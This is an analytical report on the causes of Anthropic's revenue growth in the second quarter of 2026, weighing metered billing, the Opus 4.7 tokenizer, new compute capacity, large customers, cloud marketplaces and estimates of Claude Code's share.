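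The conversations in Anthropic's *Economic Index* don't show whether agents raised spending per customer. The rise in complete delegation dates from 2025, and Claude can finish some completely delegated tasks, such as drafting a letter, in one reply. A count of conversations would also give a letter the same weight as a 60-call agent task, which costs more. Data on the number of active users and the tokens per user at the same companies in March and June would be much more informative. If tokens per user had doubled while the number of users stayed about the same, it would be hard to explain the growth without longer or more numerous tasks.

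## The case that prices, billing terms and computing supply mattered

Anthropic's revenue also depended on what it charged for each token and how many tokens it could supply, which a count of tokens per user would not measure. In the months around the second quarter, some companies moved from flat fees to metered billing, a new model split the same text into more tokens, and Anthropic began renting a large data centre in May. Any of these changes could have raised revenue even if nobody found a new use for Claude.

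### Willison's argument

The developer Simon Willison made the pricing argument on 27 May, a week after the $10.9 billion projection became public. Anthropic and OpenAI had both released new top models in April that cost more to use. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.4, and Willison estimated that, with its new tokenizer, Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cost about 1.4 times as much as Opus 4.6. Both companies had also begun charging large customers the list price for every token their agents used. Willison thought these changes began to affect corporate budgets in April.

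Individuals still got a steep discount. Over 30 days, Willison's use of Claude Code would have cost $1,199.79 at list price, but a $100 Max plan covered it. A company on the current Enterprise plan would pay about $1,220 for an engineer who worked the same way, because it pays $20 for the seat plus a charge for every token.

That twelvefold gap overstates the rise in Enterprise bills, because large companies were never on the Max plan and their old terms were less generous. Forrester's *Anthropic’s Pricing Shift Puts AI Consumption Risk Back On Customers* describes Premium seats at $200 a month, Standard seats at $40, and discounts of 10% to 15% on use of the programming interface. Losing such a discount raises a bill by 11% to 18%. Heavy users of flat-fee seats could face larger increases. Fredrik Filipsson, whose firm helps companies negotiate software contracts, thought costs could triple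 for some customers, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic Hiked the Price for Power Users Amid Complaints Its Model*.

### When metered billing reached customers

Published accounts disagree about when the billing terms changed. Forrester dates the announcement to May 2026. Gizmodo first described the change as new in April, when The Information reported it, but corrected its article because an Anthropic spokesperson said the company had introduced the terms in November 2025. Archived copies of Anthropic's support page roughly confirm this. They show metered terms by January and apply them to all new Enterprise customers by February.

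| Date | Change | Who paid on the new terms by 30 June |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic introduces a seat fee plus metered use | Enterprise customers who signed up for it |
| February 2026 | All new Enterprise contracts are metered, and one $20 seat covers chat, Claude Code and Cowork | Every new Enterprise customer |
| 16 April 2026 | Opus 4.7 counts more tokens in the same text | Metered customers who switched to it |
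| At renewal | Old flat-fee Enterprise contracts become metered | Customers whose contracts ran out in time |

Smaller companies reached metered Enterprise plans in other ways. Licenseware's *Anthropic Split the Enterprise Seat From the Meter* recounts that on 12 February Anthropic began selling these plans online, without a salesperson, on the same metered terms. Other companies outgrew the flat-fee Team plan. AI Productivity's *Anthropic's Enterprise Jump to API Pricing Hits Teams at 150 Users* relays a Reddit post of 7 March from a technology lead whose company had passed the 150-user limit and had to upgrade. Its staff reportedly ran up hundreds of dollars in metered charges within hours.

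Most of the old flat-fee Enterprise contracts had probably not converted by the end of June 2026. According to Anthropic's *How am I billed for my Enterprise plan?*, they convert at the next renewal unless the customer asks to move sooner, and Willison notes that these customers tend to sign for a year. One-year contracts that came up for renewal between November 2025 and June 2026 began between November 2024 and June 2025, when Anthropic was much smaller. Its revenue was $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 and about $3.4 billion in the second. A company that bought flat-fee seats in September 2025 could have kept them until September 2026.

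Conversions could have raised revenue by at most 40%, if flat fees supplied 20% of revenue in the first quarter. That share is assumed from the first half of 2026, when metered use supplied the other 80%. To reach the maximum, all the flat fees would have had to come from old Enterprise seats, and every one of those seats would have had to triple in cost on 1 April. The real effect must have been far smaller, because the 20% includes individual and Team subscribers, who stayed on flat fees. If old Enterprise seats brought in 5% of revenue and a third of them converted at triple the cost, revenue would have risen by about 3%.

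Metered billing probably mattered more for new customers. If an engineer used $300 worth of tokens in March and $900 worth in June, the employer would have paid $200 each month on an old Premium seat, provided the seat's limits allowed that much use. On the new plan, it would have paid $320 in March and $920 in June. The new billing terms let Anthropic earn money from the engineer's increased use, though they didn't cause the increase.

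### The Opus 4.7 tokenizer

Anthropic released Opus 4.7 on 16 April at the same list price as Opus 4.6, $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. At launch it said the new tokenizer could turn the same text into 1.0 to 1.35 times as many tokens, depending on the content. AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview* (2026) reports that Anthropic's pricing page later gave a figure of "approximately 30% more tokens" for Claude 4.7 and later models. At that rate, a document that used to count as 100,000 tokens would count as 130,000 and cost 65 cents to read instead of 50, so a dollar would buy about 23% less text.

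None of this affected the first quarter. It could affect 76 of the second quarter's 91 days, but only for customers who switched models. Those who stayed with Opus 4.6 or used the cheaper Sonnet 4.6 paid the same as before. A newer flagship, Claude Fable 5, had little time to change what customers paid. According to AllMind, it went on sale on 9 June, and Anthropic disabled it from 12 to 30 June because of a US export-control order.

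Earlier improvements in models had often made tasks cheaper, but Opus 4.7 did not. The venture investor Tomasz Tunguz gives the example of Opus 4.5, which cost 67% more per token than Sonnet but needed 76% fewer tokens to reach the same result, so a task that cost $1 with Sonnet cost 40 cents with Opus 4.5.

Anthropic also changed how much the model thinks by default before it answers, and customers pay for the thinking tokens too. Earlier in the year, Claude Code defaulted to medium effort. Its creator, Boris Cherny, told critics this was a response to complaints about token use, according to Gizmodo. With Opus 4.7, Anthropic raised the default to "xhigh", the second-highest level. It said the new model used tokens more efficiently at every level in an internal coding test, but a developer who moved from medium effort to the new default could still use more tokens.

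Two studies measured how real bills changed. In *Opus 4.7's New Tokenizer*, Summerville examined over a million requests from people who had mainly used Opus 4.6 and then switched to Opus 4.7. The requests were sent through OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. OpenRouter keeps its own token count, which doesn't change with the model, so Summerville could compare the cost of equal amounts of text. The same text came to 32% to 45% more tokens with Opus 4.7, but costs rose only 12% to 27% on prompts of more than 2,000 tokens. Costs fell slightly on shorter prompts because the new model's answers were much shorter.

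Summerville says prompt caching offset most of the extra tokens, but it could have kept costs from rising as much as the token count only if a larger share of the input came from the cache after the switch. If cached input, new input and output all grow by 30%, the bill also grows by 30%, whatever the discount on cached text. The 60-call agent task that cost $2.43 in the earlier example would cost $3.16. People may have been running longer sessions, or their software may have become better at reusing text. In either case, the 12% to 27% rise in costs combines the tokenizer's effect with a change in how people used the model.

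Jellyfish's *The Opus 4.7 Tokenizer Tax* estimates that costs rose by an average of 17% among 17,000 Claude Code users who switched to Opus 4.7, after adjusting for the type and amount of work each developer did. This estimate is more relevant to revenue than one based on a fixed piece of text, because it measures the cost of a developer's work. The increase was smaller for users whose work involved more thinking by the model. However, a higher estimated cost would have brought Anthropic no extra revenue from developers on flat-fee plans.

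### How much the tokenizer could explain

If the full 30% applied to half of all billed use and customers did the same work as before, revenue would rise by 15%. It actually grew 2.44-fold, so other causes would have to explain 2.12-fold growth (2.44 ÷ 1.15). The one-half share is an assumption, and the table shows how much the result depends on it.

| Rise in cost | Share of billed use affected | Revenue multiplied by | Growth left to explain | Share of growth on the logarithmic scale |
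|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | half | 1.085 | 2.25 | 9% |
| 30% | half | 1.15 | 2.12 | 16% |
| 30% | all | 1.30 | 1.88 | 29% |

The last row is too high for this quarter. About a fifth of revenue came from flat fees, which don't rise with the token count, and Opus 4.7 was on sale for only five-sixths of the quarter. Even if every metered customer had switched on the first day, the tokenizer would have added about 20%. Adding the 3% from the converted-contracts example to the middle row leaves growth of about 2.06 times.

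So the tokenizer probably explains a noticeable part of the growth, but well under half. Its timing also limits its role, because Anthropic's run-rate had already passed $30 billion by 6 April, ten days before Opus 4.7 came out. According to Nolan, Anthropic estimated that price cuts and discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million in the following quarter. A similar estimate for April to June would be better than any of these assumptions.

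### Rationing and the SpaceX data centre

Anthropic rationed access to Claude during the computing shortage of early 2026, according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. It gave individual subscribers a usage allowance for each five-hour period and reduced that allowance at busy times of day. It also limited how fast API customers could send requests.

On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take all the capacity of Colossus 1, SpaceX's data centre in Memphis, which would give it more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips within the month. Most of its other large deals would deliver later, and capacity from Google and Broadcom, for example, would not start to arrive until 2027. The same day, Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits on Claude Code for individual, Team and flat-fee Enterprise plans, stopped reducing limits at peak hours for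 individuals, and considerably raised the API request limits for Opus models.

Chief executive Dario Amodei said the SpaceX deal was meant to raise limits for Pro and Max subscribers, according to Ars Technica's *Anthropic raises Claude Code usage limits, credits new deal with SpaceX* (2026). But those subscribers pay a flat fee, so doubling their allowance did not directly increase revenue. It might have persuaded some people to subscribe or stay, and others that they no longer needed the more expensive plan. The higher limits on the programming interface were a more direct source of revenue, because a company whose software had been hitting the Opus limit could immediately send more requests and pay for each one.

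Bloomberg's *Anthropic Signs Computing Deal With SpaceX to Meet AI Demand* (2026) presents the deal as a response to surging demand. Run-rate growth slowed after the limits rose, though it should have sped up if much of that demand had been waiting for hardware. Between 12 February and 6 April, while Anthropic was rationing access, the run-rate grew by more than 50% a month. From then until it passed $47 billion in May, it grew by 30% to 50% a month, depending on the exact day it reached that level. Between May and the end of July, it grew by about 15% a month. It also added fewer dollars per month after May than in the period just before.

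Colossus 1 contributed little to the $47 billion run-rate. The run-rate uses a 28-day window, so a figure reached on 20 May would include metered sales from as early as 23 April, two weeks before the announcement. Growth in June might still have slowed even more without the new capacity, and the loss of Fable 5 probably held sales back for part of that month.

In the second quarter, Anthropic spent 48 cents on computing and infrastructure for each dollar of revenue, according to Parekh, which comes to about $5.5 billion. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the half-year, which leaves about $3.4 billion, or 72 cents per dollar of revenue, for the first quarter. Spending on computing therefore rose by 63% while revenue rose by 144%, so Anthropic earned about 50% more revenue per dollar of computing than in the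 first quarter.

Anthropic may have achieved that improvement by charging more for the same work, keeping its machines busier, making its software more efficient, or moving hardware from training new models to serving customers. The SpaceX contract may also explain some of it. The full price was $1.25 billion a month, but Anthropic paid a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came online, according to Traders Union's *Anthropic agrees to $1.25 billion monthly payments, Freda Duan reveals*. Spending would then understate how much hardware Anthropic had added. Even so, Anthropic's sales more than doubled on 63% more spending, so something besides the size of its budget must have changed.

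The shortage probably continued after June. In the third quarter, Anthropic spent $5.0 billion on short-term computing, which it said "costs significantly more" than capacity under its long-term contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It probably wouldn't have paid the higher price if it had plenty of cheaper capacity unused.

Anthropic could use its logs to estimate unmet demand, since they record which customers were hitting the Opus limits in April. If those customers' use jumped after 6 May, while use by similar customers well below their limits kept growing as before, the difference would be a good estimate of the effect of new capacity. The estimate should exclude people who had reached monthly spending caps set by their employers, because new capacity would not let them use more.

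### Why customers paid

Willison linked the higher prices to the explanation based on agents. In Willison's view, Anthropic could charge these prices because models released in November had made agents useful enough to justify them. Uber's overspent budget looked to Willison like the reaction a seller should hope for, in which the customer dislikes the price but pays it. However, Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) reported growing resistance to the bills among some customers in early June.

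The figures for the quarter support Willison on this point. A 15% price rise increases revenue only if customers cut their use by less than 13%. For revenue to more than double, use had to roughly double even at the higher price. According to Fried (2026), in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO*, many customers could also have cut back quickly because they paid by usage and had made no multiyear commitments.

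However, a company's payment is imperfect evidence that the work was worth the money. *Anthropic shifts enterprise billing to token-based pricing* (Tarre, 2026) reports that the new Enterprise terms required customers to commit to monthly spending based on Anthropic's estimate of their token use. Some companies may therefore have paid for tokens they didn't need. OpenAI, the most obvious alternative, had also raised its prices and moved its coding agent to metered billing in April, so a company that disliked Anthropic's terms would have found similar ones there. A budget holder may also let a bill run for a few months before deciding whether it was justified.

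Still, higher prices and greater demand are compatible explanations, because each increases the revenue the other adds. A 15% price rise would have added $0.7 billion at the first quarter's level of use, but was worth $1.5 billion at the second quarter's level.

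## Who paid the $11.6 billion and through which channels

Many new consumers would mainly have raised Anthropic's subscription revenue, while companies adopting agents would mainly have raised its metered revenue. The S-1's breakdowns by billing, customer size and sales channel can therefore be used to test these explanations. Most of the breakdowns cover six, nine or twelve months, so applying them to the second quarter of 2026 takes some arithmetic.

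### Metered use and subscriptions

On 2 November, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) extended the accounts to the end of September. According to Sacra, consumption revenue in those nine months was $26.3 billion (79% of the total) and subscription revenue was $6.9 billion (21%). For the first half of the year, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) gives consumption revenue of about $13.1 billion, which leaves $3.2 billion for subscriptions.

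Neither account gives consumption revenue for the second quarter separately, but the first-half figures set limits on it. Consumption revenue in the first quarter can't have exceeded Anthropic's total of $4.731 billion, so it must have supplied at least $8.4 billion, or 72%, of second-quarter revenue. Even if all first-quarter revenue came from consumption, consumption revenue rose by $3.6 billion between the quarters, which is 53% of the total increase. The true share of the increase was higher, because Anthropic also sold subscriptions in the first quarter. The table shows how that share varies with first-quarter subscription sales.

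| Subscriptions' share of first-quarter revenue | Their share of second-quarter revenue | Consumption's share of the increase |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 23% | 67% |
| 20% | 19% | 81% |
| 30% | 15% | 95% |

Unless subscription revenue fell in the second quarter, it can't have been much more than a third of first-quarter revenue. Most of the growth therefore came from metered use, as expected if coding tools or agents drove it. The rise in consumer use that Quartz and CNBC mentioned in May can explain only a smaller part. In the table's middle row, subscription revenue grew by $1.3 billion, some of it from businesses.

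However, subscription revenue lags behind sign-ups. Someone who started paying $20 a month on 15 June added about $10 to second-quarter revenue and $60 to the third quarter's. Subscription revenue in the third quarter was $3.7 billion, calculated by subtracting the first half from the nine-month total, which is more than in the previous two quarters combined. Some of the third quarter's subscribers probably joined in the spring.

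The billing categories don't separate businesses from consumers, although Kahn describes the $13.1 billion as coming from enterprise customers, in contrast to individual subscriptions. The $250 a month that a law firm pays for ten standard seats on the Team plan is subscription revenue from a business, while a student who buys $10 of tokens to build a game is a consumer who pays by usage. Individual subscribers can also pay for use beyond their plan's limits, and that revenue probably counts as consumption.

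Some customers generate both subscription and consumption revenue. If Anthropic books an Enterprise customer's seat fee and usage separately, 98% of a $920 monthly bill for one engineer is consumption revenue. The $200 fee for an old Premium seat was all subscription revenue. When a flat-fee contract converted to usage billing at renewal, revenue therefore moved from subscription to consumption even if the engineer's work stayed the same.

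PitchBook's Harrison Rolfes told Morningstar that enterprise customers supplied roughly 80% of revenue. That figure doesn't confirm Kahn's description, because the enterprise share would match the metered share only if businesses spent about as much on subscriptions as individuals spent on metered use. That may be roughly true, but the S-1's billing split is not evidence for it.

### Large and small customers

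In the year to 30 September 2026, more than 11,900 customers each paid Anthropic at least $100,000, according to Sacra. Together they paid $26.1 billion, or 74% of that year's revenue, an average of $2.2 million each. About 40 million smaller customers paid the other $9.2 billion.

The smaller customers paid about $230 on average, close to the $240 that a year of Claude Pro costs when paid monthly. But the group ranges from people who subscribed for a single month to businesses that spent $90,000. If it included 100,000 businesses that spent $20,000 each, they would account for $2 billion, and everyone else in the group would have paid $180 on average.

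The second quarter produced about a third of that year's revenue. To supply half of the quarter's revenue, small customers would have had to pay $5.8 billion, or 63% of their spending for the whole year, in those three months. That is very unlikely, so large customers almost certainly supplied most of it. However, "large" here refers to a customer's total spending by September, and some of these companies were still small customers in the spring.

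A year earlier, 950 customers had spent more than $100,000, according to *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026). The number of such customers then grew 12.5-fold, about as fast as annual revenue. Some of that growth must have come from new customers, but existing customers could also join the group by buying more. A company that had spent $11,500 the year before and matched the ninefold average increase among existing customers would have reached $103,500.

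Fried reports that nearly 2,000 customers pay at least $1 million a year and 250 pay at least $10 million. Anthropic counted more than 500 customers paying at least $1 million in February and more than 1,000 in April. Another 500 customers paying exactly $1 million each would have added only $0.5 billion to the run-rate, which rose by $16 billion between the two counts. Nearly all of that rise must have come from customers' spending above their first $1 million or from customers who paid less than $1 million.

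The autumn count may also be stricter than April's, which annualized each customer's current spending. If the autumn count is based on actual payments over twelve months, it leaves out a company that started spending $200,000 a month in July. That company had paid $600,000 by the end of September, although its annual rate was $2.4 million.

Half of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, pay Anthropic at least $100,000 a year. Fried adds that less than 0.1% of these companies' total expenses went to Anthropic in the third quarter. A company with expenses of $5 billion that quarter could still have paid Anthropic almost $5 million.

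In June, Axios cited data from Ramp, a provider of corporate cards and expense software, in which Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers for the first time in April. The timing supports the view that companies were still adopting Claude as the second quarter began. But the lead also depends on OpenAI's count, and a shop with one $20 plan counts as much as a bank with a $10 million bill. The data also covers only payments by Ramp's clients, and it may miss those who buy Claude through Amazon or Google, because their money goes to the cloud provider first.

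### The five largest customers

In 2025, two unnamed customers each supplied 12% of Anthropic's revenue, or about $550 million each. *Anthropic招股书，全招了*, from the Chinese technology site 量子位 (2026), cites a Reuters report on a draft of the S-1 for these figures. The Information had earlier reported that the two largest customers brought in about $1.2 billion when Anthropic's run-rate was around $4 billion.

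Some investors guessed that these two were Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and GitHub Copilot, Microsoft's programming assistant. 量子位 calls the guess reasonable, since both products offer Claude to programmers, but says it is only a guess. If it is right, each of these customers represents many programmers who pay Cursor or GitHub and may never have had an Anthropic account.

According to Sacra, no customer supplied more than 10% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and the five largest together supplied about 25%. Revenue was more concentrated in 2025, when two customers supplied 24%. Those two may still have spent far more in 2026 than in 2025. A customer that paid $550 million in 2025 could have paid $3.3 billion in the first nine months of 2026 without passing 10%.

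Sacra also reports that customers outside the top five supplied 79% of third-quarter revenue, so the top five supplied 21%. Subtracting the third quarter from the nine months gives an estimate for the first half:

| Period in 2026 | Total revenue | Top five's share | Top five's revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| January to September | $33.24 billion | about 25% | $8.31 billion |
| July to September | $16.96 billion | 21% | $3.56 billion |
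| January to June, by subtraction | $16.29 billion | 29% | $4.75 billion |

The first-half share is approximate because both inputs are rounded. If 25% means 24.5% to 25.5%, and 79% means 78.5% to 79.5%, the share is between 28% and 31%. "About 25%" may be a looser figure, which would widen the range slightly.

Apart from rounding, the 29% estimate is a minimum. It is too low if the five largest customers of the third quarter were not also the five largest of the nine months. The nine-month top five can't have paid more in the third quarter than that quarter's own top five, so they paid at most $3.56 billion then and at least $4.75 billion in the first half. The first half's own top five must have paid at least as much.

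These five customers' contribution to the second quarter's growth depends on their share of first-quarter revenue. If they supplied 29% of revenue in each quarter, their spending rose from $1.4 billion to $3.4 billion, which is 29% of the total increase. If they supplied 25% in the first quarter, they supplied 31% in the second and 35% of the increase. If they supplied 35% in the first quarter, they supplied 27% in the second and 21% of the increase. Five companies' decisions may therefore account for roughly a fifth to a third of the growth, so explaining them would be more useful than another survey of thousands of small businesses. Still, in all three cases other customers supplied at least 65% of the increase.

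*Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) concludes that customer concentration "is not a major issue". The fall in the largest customers' shares supports this view for an investor worried about losing a single customer. But spending is still concentrated among a few hundred companies. The top five customers spent $8.3 billion and the other 245 in Fried's highest group spent at least $10 million each, which makes a minimum of about $10.8 billion. If Fried's count covers the year to September, these 250 customers supplied at least 30% of that year's revenue.

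### Sales through cloud marketplaces

Many of these customers buy Claude through a cloud marketplace rather than paying Anthropic directly. These marketplaces are stores run by Amazon, Google or Microsoft that add the cost to the customer's cloud bill. Nearly 50% of first-half revenue came through them, according to Fried. The earlier shares come from 量子位, and the table converts them into dollars where its article doesn't.

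| Period | Share of revenue through marketplaces | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 11% | $5 million |
| 2024 | 32% | $124 million |
| 2025 | 47% | $2.16 billion |
| First half of 2026 | nearly 50% | about $8 billion |

The customer in these sales is the company that orders Claude. The cloud provider collects the payment and keeps a fee, so the sales don't make Amazon or Google one of Anthropic's largest customers. At the end of 2025, customers owed Anthropic $909 million, and cloud providers were responsible for collecting 60% of it. Only 47% of the year's revenue came through them. The difference is perhaps because marketplace payments took longer to arrive or because marketplace sales rose late in the year.

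Marketplaces make Claude easier to buy, because a bank that already has a contract, an account and payment terms with Amazon doesn't have to arrange them again with Anthropic. Anthropic also benefits from the cloud companies' sales staff, who already know the bank. This may have helped revenue grow quickly once customers wanted Claude, but it probably didn't cause the second-quarter jump. The marketplaces' share rose only slightly between 2025 and the first half of 2026, so direct sales grew nearly as fast. Each channel brought in more than three times as much in those six months as in all of 2025.

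Marketplace sales make Anthropic's revenue harder to compare with other companies' because companies can report these sales in two ways. Anthropic reports them gross, counting the customer's whole payment as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a sales and marketing expense. A company that reports net counts only what it receives after the fee. In 2025 Anthropic paid about $351 million in fees on $2.16 billion of these sales, or roughly 16%.

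| A $100 marketplace sale | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $84 |
| Fee recorded as an expense | $16 | $0 |
| Left to cover other costs | $84 | $84 |

Both methods give the same profit, but the company that reports gross appears 19% larger. Under US accounting rules, the choice depends mainly on who controls the service before the customer receives it, so two companies with different contracts can report similar sales differently while both following the rules.

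OpenAI, which reports its own marketplace sales net of fees, complained to investors that Anthropic's method inflates its revenue by billions of dollars, according to 量子位. For 2025 the difference was only $351 million in fees, or 8% of revenue. At the $47 billion run-rate Anthropic announced in May, it would be about $3.8 billion a year if half of sales went through marketplaces and the fee stayed at 16%.

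On the same assumptions, Anthropic's net revenue in the second quarter would have been $10.6 billion instead of $11.6 billion, and its operating profit of $974 million would have been 9.2% of revenue instead of 8.4%. Growth would barely have changed, because net reporting would also lower first-quarter revenue. Revenue would still have grown 2.44-fold if the marketplace share was the same in both quarters, or 2.41-fold if it rose from 45% to 52%. The accounting choice OpenAI objects to therefore affects comparisons of the two companies' sizes but explains almost none of Anthropic's growth.

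### Revenue from customers who broke the rules

Anthropic estimated that customers who violated its usage policy or commercial terms supplied 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Sacra. That is between $1.7 billion and $2.3 billion. At the same rate, they would have supplied $0.6 billion to $0.8 billion of second-quarter revenue. Even if all $2.3 billion had come in that quarter, it would explain only about a third of the increase from the first quarter.

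The estimate covers customers who broke the terms, but they may also have used Claude in permitted ways. If a company broke the terms on one project and followed them on ten others, the estimate might include all of its spending. Anthropic would therefore not necessarily lose 5% to 7% if it stopped every violation.

Fried reports that some outside experts think much of this revenue comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. Fried keeps this opinion separate from what Anthropic disclosed. Customers can break Anthropic's rules in many other ways, such as using Claude to write malware or using it from a country where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

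If the experts are right, a small part of the quarter's revenue came from other AI developers' training budgets, which have little to do with demand for coding tools or office agents. This revenue would be hard to spot in the other breakdowns, because a developer who paid by the token would look like any other business in the consumption revenue, and one who spread the questions over thousands of cheap accounts would look like thousands of the 40 million small customers.

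## How much of the revenue came from coding

Published estimates of coding's share of second-quarter revenue range from 17% to 69%. Anthropic's S-1 and its amendments don't break down revenue by product, according to FutureSearch, an online forecasting service. The last official figure for Claude Code is a run-rate of $2.5 billion in February, and all later figures are outside estimates.

### Claude Code, coding and agents

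Some of the disagreement is about what to count. Claude Code revenue is what customers pay Anthropic for that product alone. Coding revenue also includes what the makers of Cursor, GitHub Copilot and similar products pay for Claude's models, and what companies pay to use the models in programming tools they build themselves. Agent revenue includes Claude Code, office work in Cowork and customer service agents on the Claude Platform, but excludes coding help in the chat window, such as when a student pastes in a broken function.

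Suppose a retailer pays Anthropic $50,000 a month for Claude Code, $30,000 for a customer service agent, $10,000 for Cowork and $10,000 for chat about marketing copy. It also pays Cursor, which passes $8,000 of that on to Anthropic. Claude Code then accounts for 46% of the $108,000 that Anthropic receives. Coding accounts for 54%, because it includes the money from Cursor, and agents account for up to 91% if everything except chat is counted. Reports on the same customer could correctly give any of these percentages, depending on which category they measure.

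Before Claude Code took off, much of Anthropic's coding revenue came through other companies' products. Asplund's *Claude Code vs. Cursor* linked Anthropic's growth in early 2025 to heavy use of its models by the code-generating products Cursor, Bolt.new and Vercel's v0. In *Anthropic's ChatGPT*, Asplund estimated that Claude Code supplied only 8% of the company's revenue in July 2025. That figure excludes revenue from those three customers, so it understates coding's total share.

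### Where Claude Code's revenue is booked

Anthropic's split between subscription and consumption revenue doesn't show how much came from Claude Code either, because Claude Code brings in both. The table shows which category one developer's payments would probably fall into under three arrangements.

| Monthly arrangement | Subscription revenue | Consumption revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Max plan, use within its limits | $100 | $0 |
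| Max plan, plus $40 of use beyond its limits | $100 | $40 |
| Enterprise seat, plus $300 of tokens | $20 | $300 |

The Max fee covers chat as well as Claude Code. If a developer uses 95% of their tokens in Claude Code but spends only half of their working time there, Anthropic could attribute either $95 or $50 of the $100 fee to Claude Code, depending on whether it counts tokens or time.

Press accounts often call the metered part "API revenue", after the programming interface, which makes it sound separate from Claude Code. 吕 (2026), in *不到一年增长超七倍，Anthropic年化收入突破650亿美元*, attributes 75% to 85% of revenue to companies' API calls and calls Claude Code the central variable in the growth, but gives no revenue figure for it. That 75% to 85% includes both the Claude Code tokens used by an Enterprise customer's engineers and the tokens used by programs unrelated to coding, such as a bank's fraud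 checker.

### The $8 billion figure

*Anthropic's Q2 Revenue Overtook OpenAI for the First Time* (Park, 2026), an August article on the news site Forkast, gives the highest estimate. It estimates that Claude Code contributed about $8 billion, or 69%, of the quarter's $11.555 billion in revenue. The same $8 billion figure also circulates as an annual run-rate, credited to Sacra. At that rate, Claude Code would have earned Anthropic $2 billion in the quarter, or 17% of its revenue.

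Park cites Bloomberg and Reuters for Anthropic's total revenue but gives no source for Claude Code's share. Forkast calls Park a "Forkast mind", one of 12, so Park may be a program. The attribution to Sacra is also unconfirmed, since Sacra's profile of Anthropic contained no revenue figure for Claude Code in late November. But Sacra normally publishes annual rates, including its $400 million figure for Claude Code in July 2025 and its figures for Cursor. If the $8 billion came from Sacra, it was very probably an annual rate that a later writer mistook for quarterly revenue.

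Park's own numbers also make the quarterly reading hard to believe. Park attributes 80% to 85% of revenue to companies' use of the API, including Claude Code. The quarterly reading would therefore leave only $1.2 billion to $1.8 billion for every other metered use of Claude, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot and customer service bots.

A later estimate of the market is stronger evidence. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), the venture firm's report on business spending, estimates that the AI labs' own coding agents were earning $24 billion a year from companies by September. Rojas (2026), in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year*, identifies these agents as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. But $8 billion a quarter is $32 billion a year, a third more than the two products together were earning from companies months later.

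Individual subscribers, whom Menlo's figure leaves out, could hardly make up the difference. All of Anthropic's subscriptions probably brought in about $9 billion a year at the second quarter's pace. Even if all of that came from Claude Code, it would make up the difference only if Codex earned no more than about $1 billion a year from companies and Claude Code's sales to companies didn't grow at all over the summer.

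### The February benchmark and the claims of 50–60%

The annual reading fits the earlier figures much better. In the February statement quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic said Claude Code's run-rate had more than doubled since the start of the year, so it began 2026 below $1.25 billion. Weekly users had also doubled, which suggests most of the increase came from new users. The table combines these figures with outside estimates by Asplund for July 2025 and FutureSearch for October 2026.

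| Date | Claude Code's annual rate | Anthropic's annual rate | Claude Code's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | $0.4 billion | $5 billion | 8% |
| Start of 2026 | under $1.25 billion | about $9 billion | under 14% |
| 12 February 2026 | $2.5 billion | $14 billion | 18% |
| End of October 2026 | $16–19 billion | $81 billion | 20–23% |

A 69% share in the second quarter would be a large spike between 18% in February and less than a quarter in October. An $8 billion run-rate would have been 17% of the $47 billion Anthropic reached in May, which is close to February's share. But this isn't independent confirmation, because an analyst could have got a similar figure, $8.4 billion, by applying February's share to May's total.

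In spring, some accounts put the share much higher. AI Tool Briefing's *Anthropic's $965B IPO*, last updated on 3 June, puts Claude Code at 50% to 60% of the run-rate, citing only "reporting through the spring". That is $23.5 billion to $28.2 billion of the $47 billion total. To reach that from $2.5 billion in February, Claude Code's sales would have had to double roughly every month, and by May they would have matched or passed Menlo's September figure for Claude Code and Codex combined.

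The claim may have begun as a market-share figure. AllMind reports that Menlo surveyed 495 US business decision-makers in November 2025 and put Anthropic's share of the coding category at 54%. PitchBook's 54% probably came from the same survey, and it was also a share of the market rather than of Anthropic's revenue.

### Coding products that buy Claude

Among the other coding products, Cursor's revenue is the easiest to estimate. Sacra's *Cursor* estimates that the company was earning $4 billion a year in May 2026, up from $1.2 billion at the end of 2025. That is $1 billion a quarter, equal to 9% of Anthropic's second-quarter revenue. Cursor also has to pay staff and run other models, including its own Composer 2.5, which it built on a Chinese model from Moonshot. Unless it was losing a great deal of money, it must therefore have paid Anthropic well under $1 billion a quarter.

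For the wider group, Rojas cites Menlo's estimate that independent coding companies were taking in $10.1 billion a year by September. If they spent half of that on models and 55% of the model spending went to Anthropic, it would have received about $0.7 billion a quarter, or 6% of its second-quarter revenue. The 55% is Anthropic's share of all companies' API spending in the same report. If Anthropic got all of the coding companies' model spending, that would be 11% of its second-quarter revenue. That they spent half their revenue on models is an assumption, and the September figure is too high for a quarter that ended in June.

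These sums also show why Menlo's $34 billion estimate of the coding market can't be compared directly with Anthropic's revenue. If a company pays Cursor $100 and Cursor pays Anthropic $30, the estimate includes the $100, but Anthropic's revenue includes only the $30.

### What the surveys count

Menlo's report is the best outside evidence on spending, but Menlo is an investor in Anthropic and stands to gain if the market looks large. 岳 (2026), in *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元，三年翻了100倍*, reports that the polling firm Morning Consult surveyed nearly 400 US decision-makers for the report between 8 and 26 September. Menlo combined their answers with its own market estimates to produce the dollar figures. A survey of a few hundred buyers also can't measure a worldwide market very precisely.

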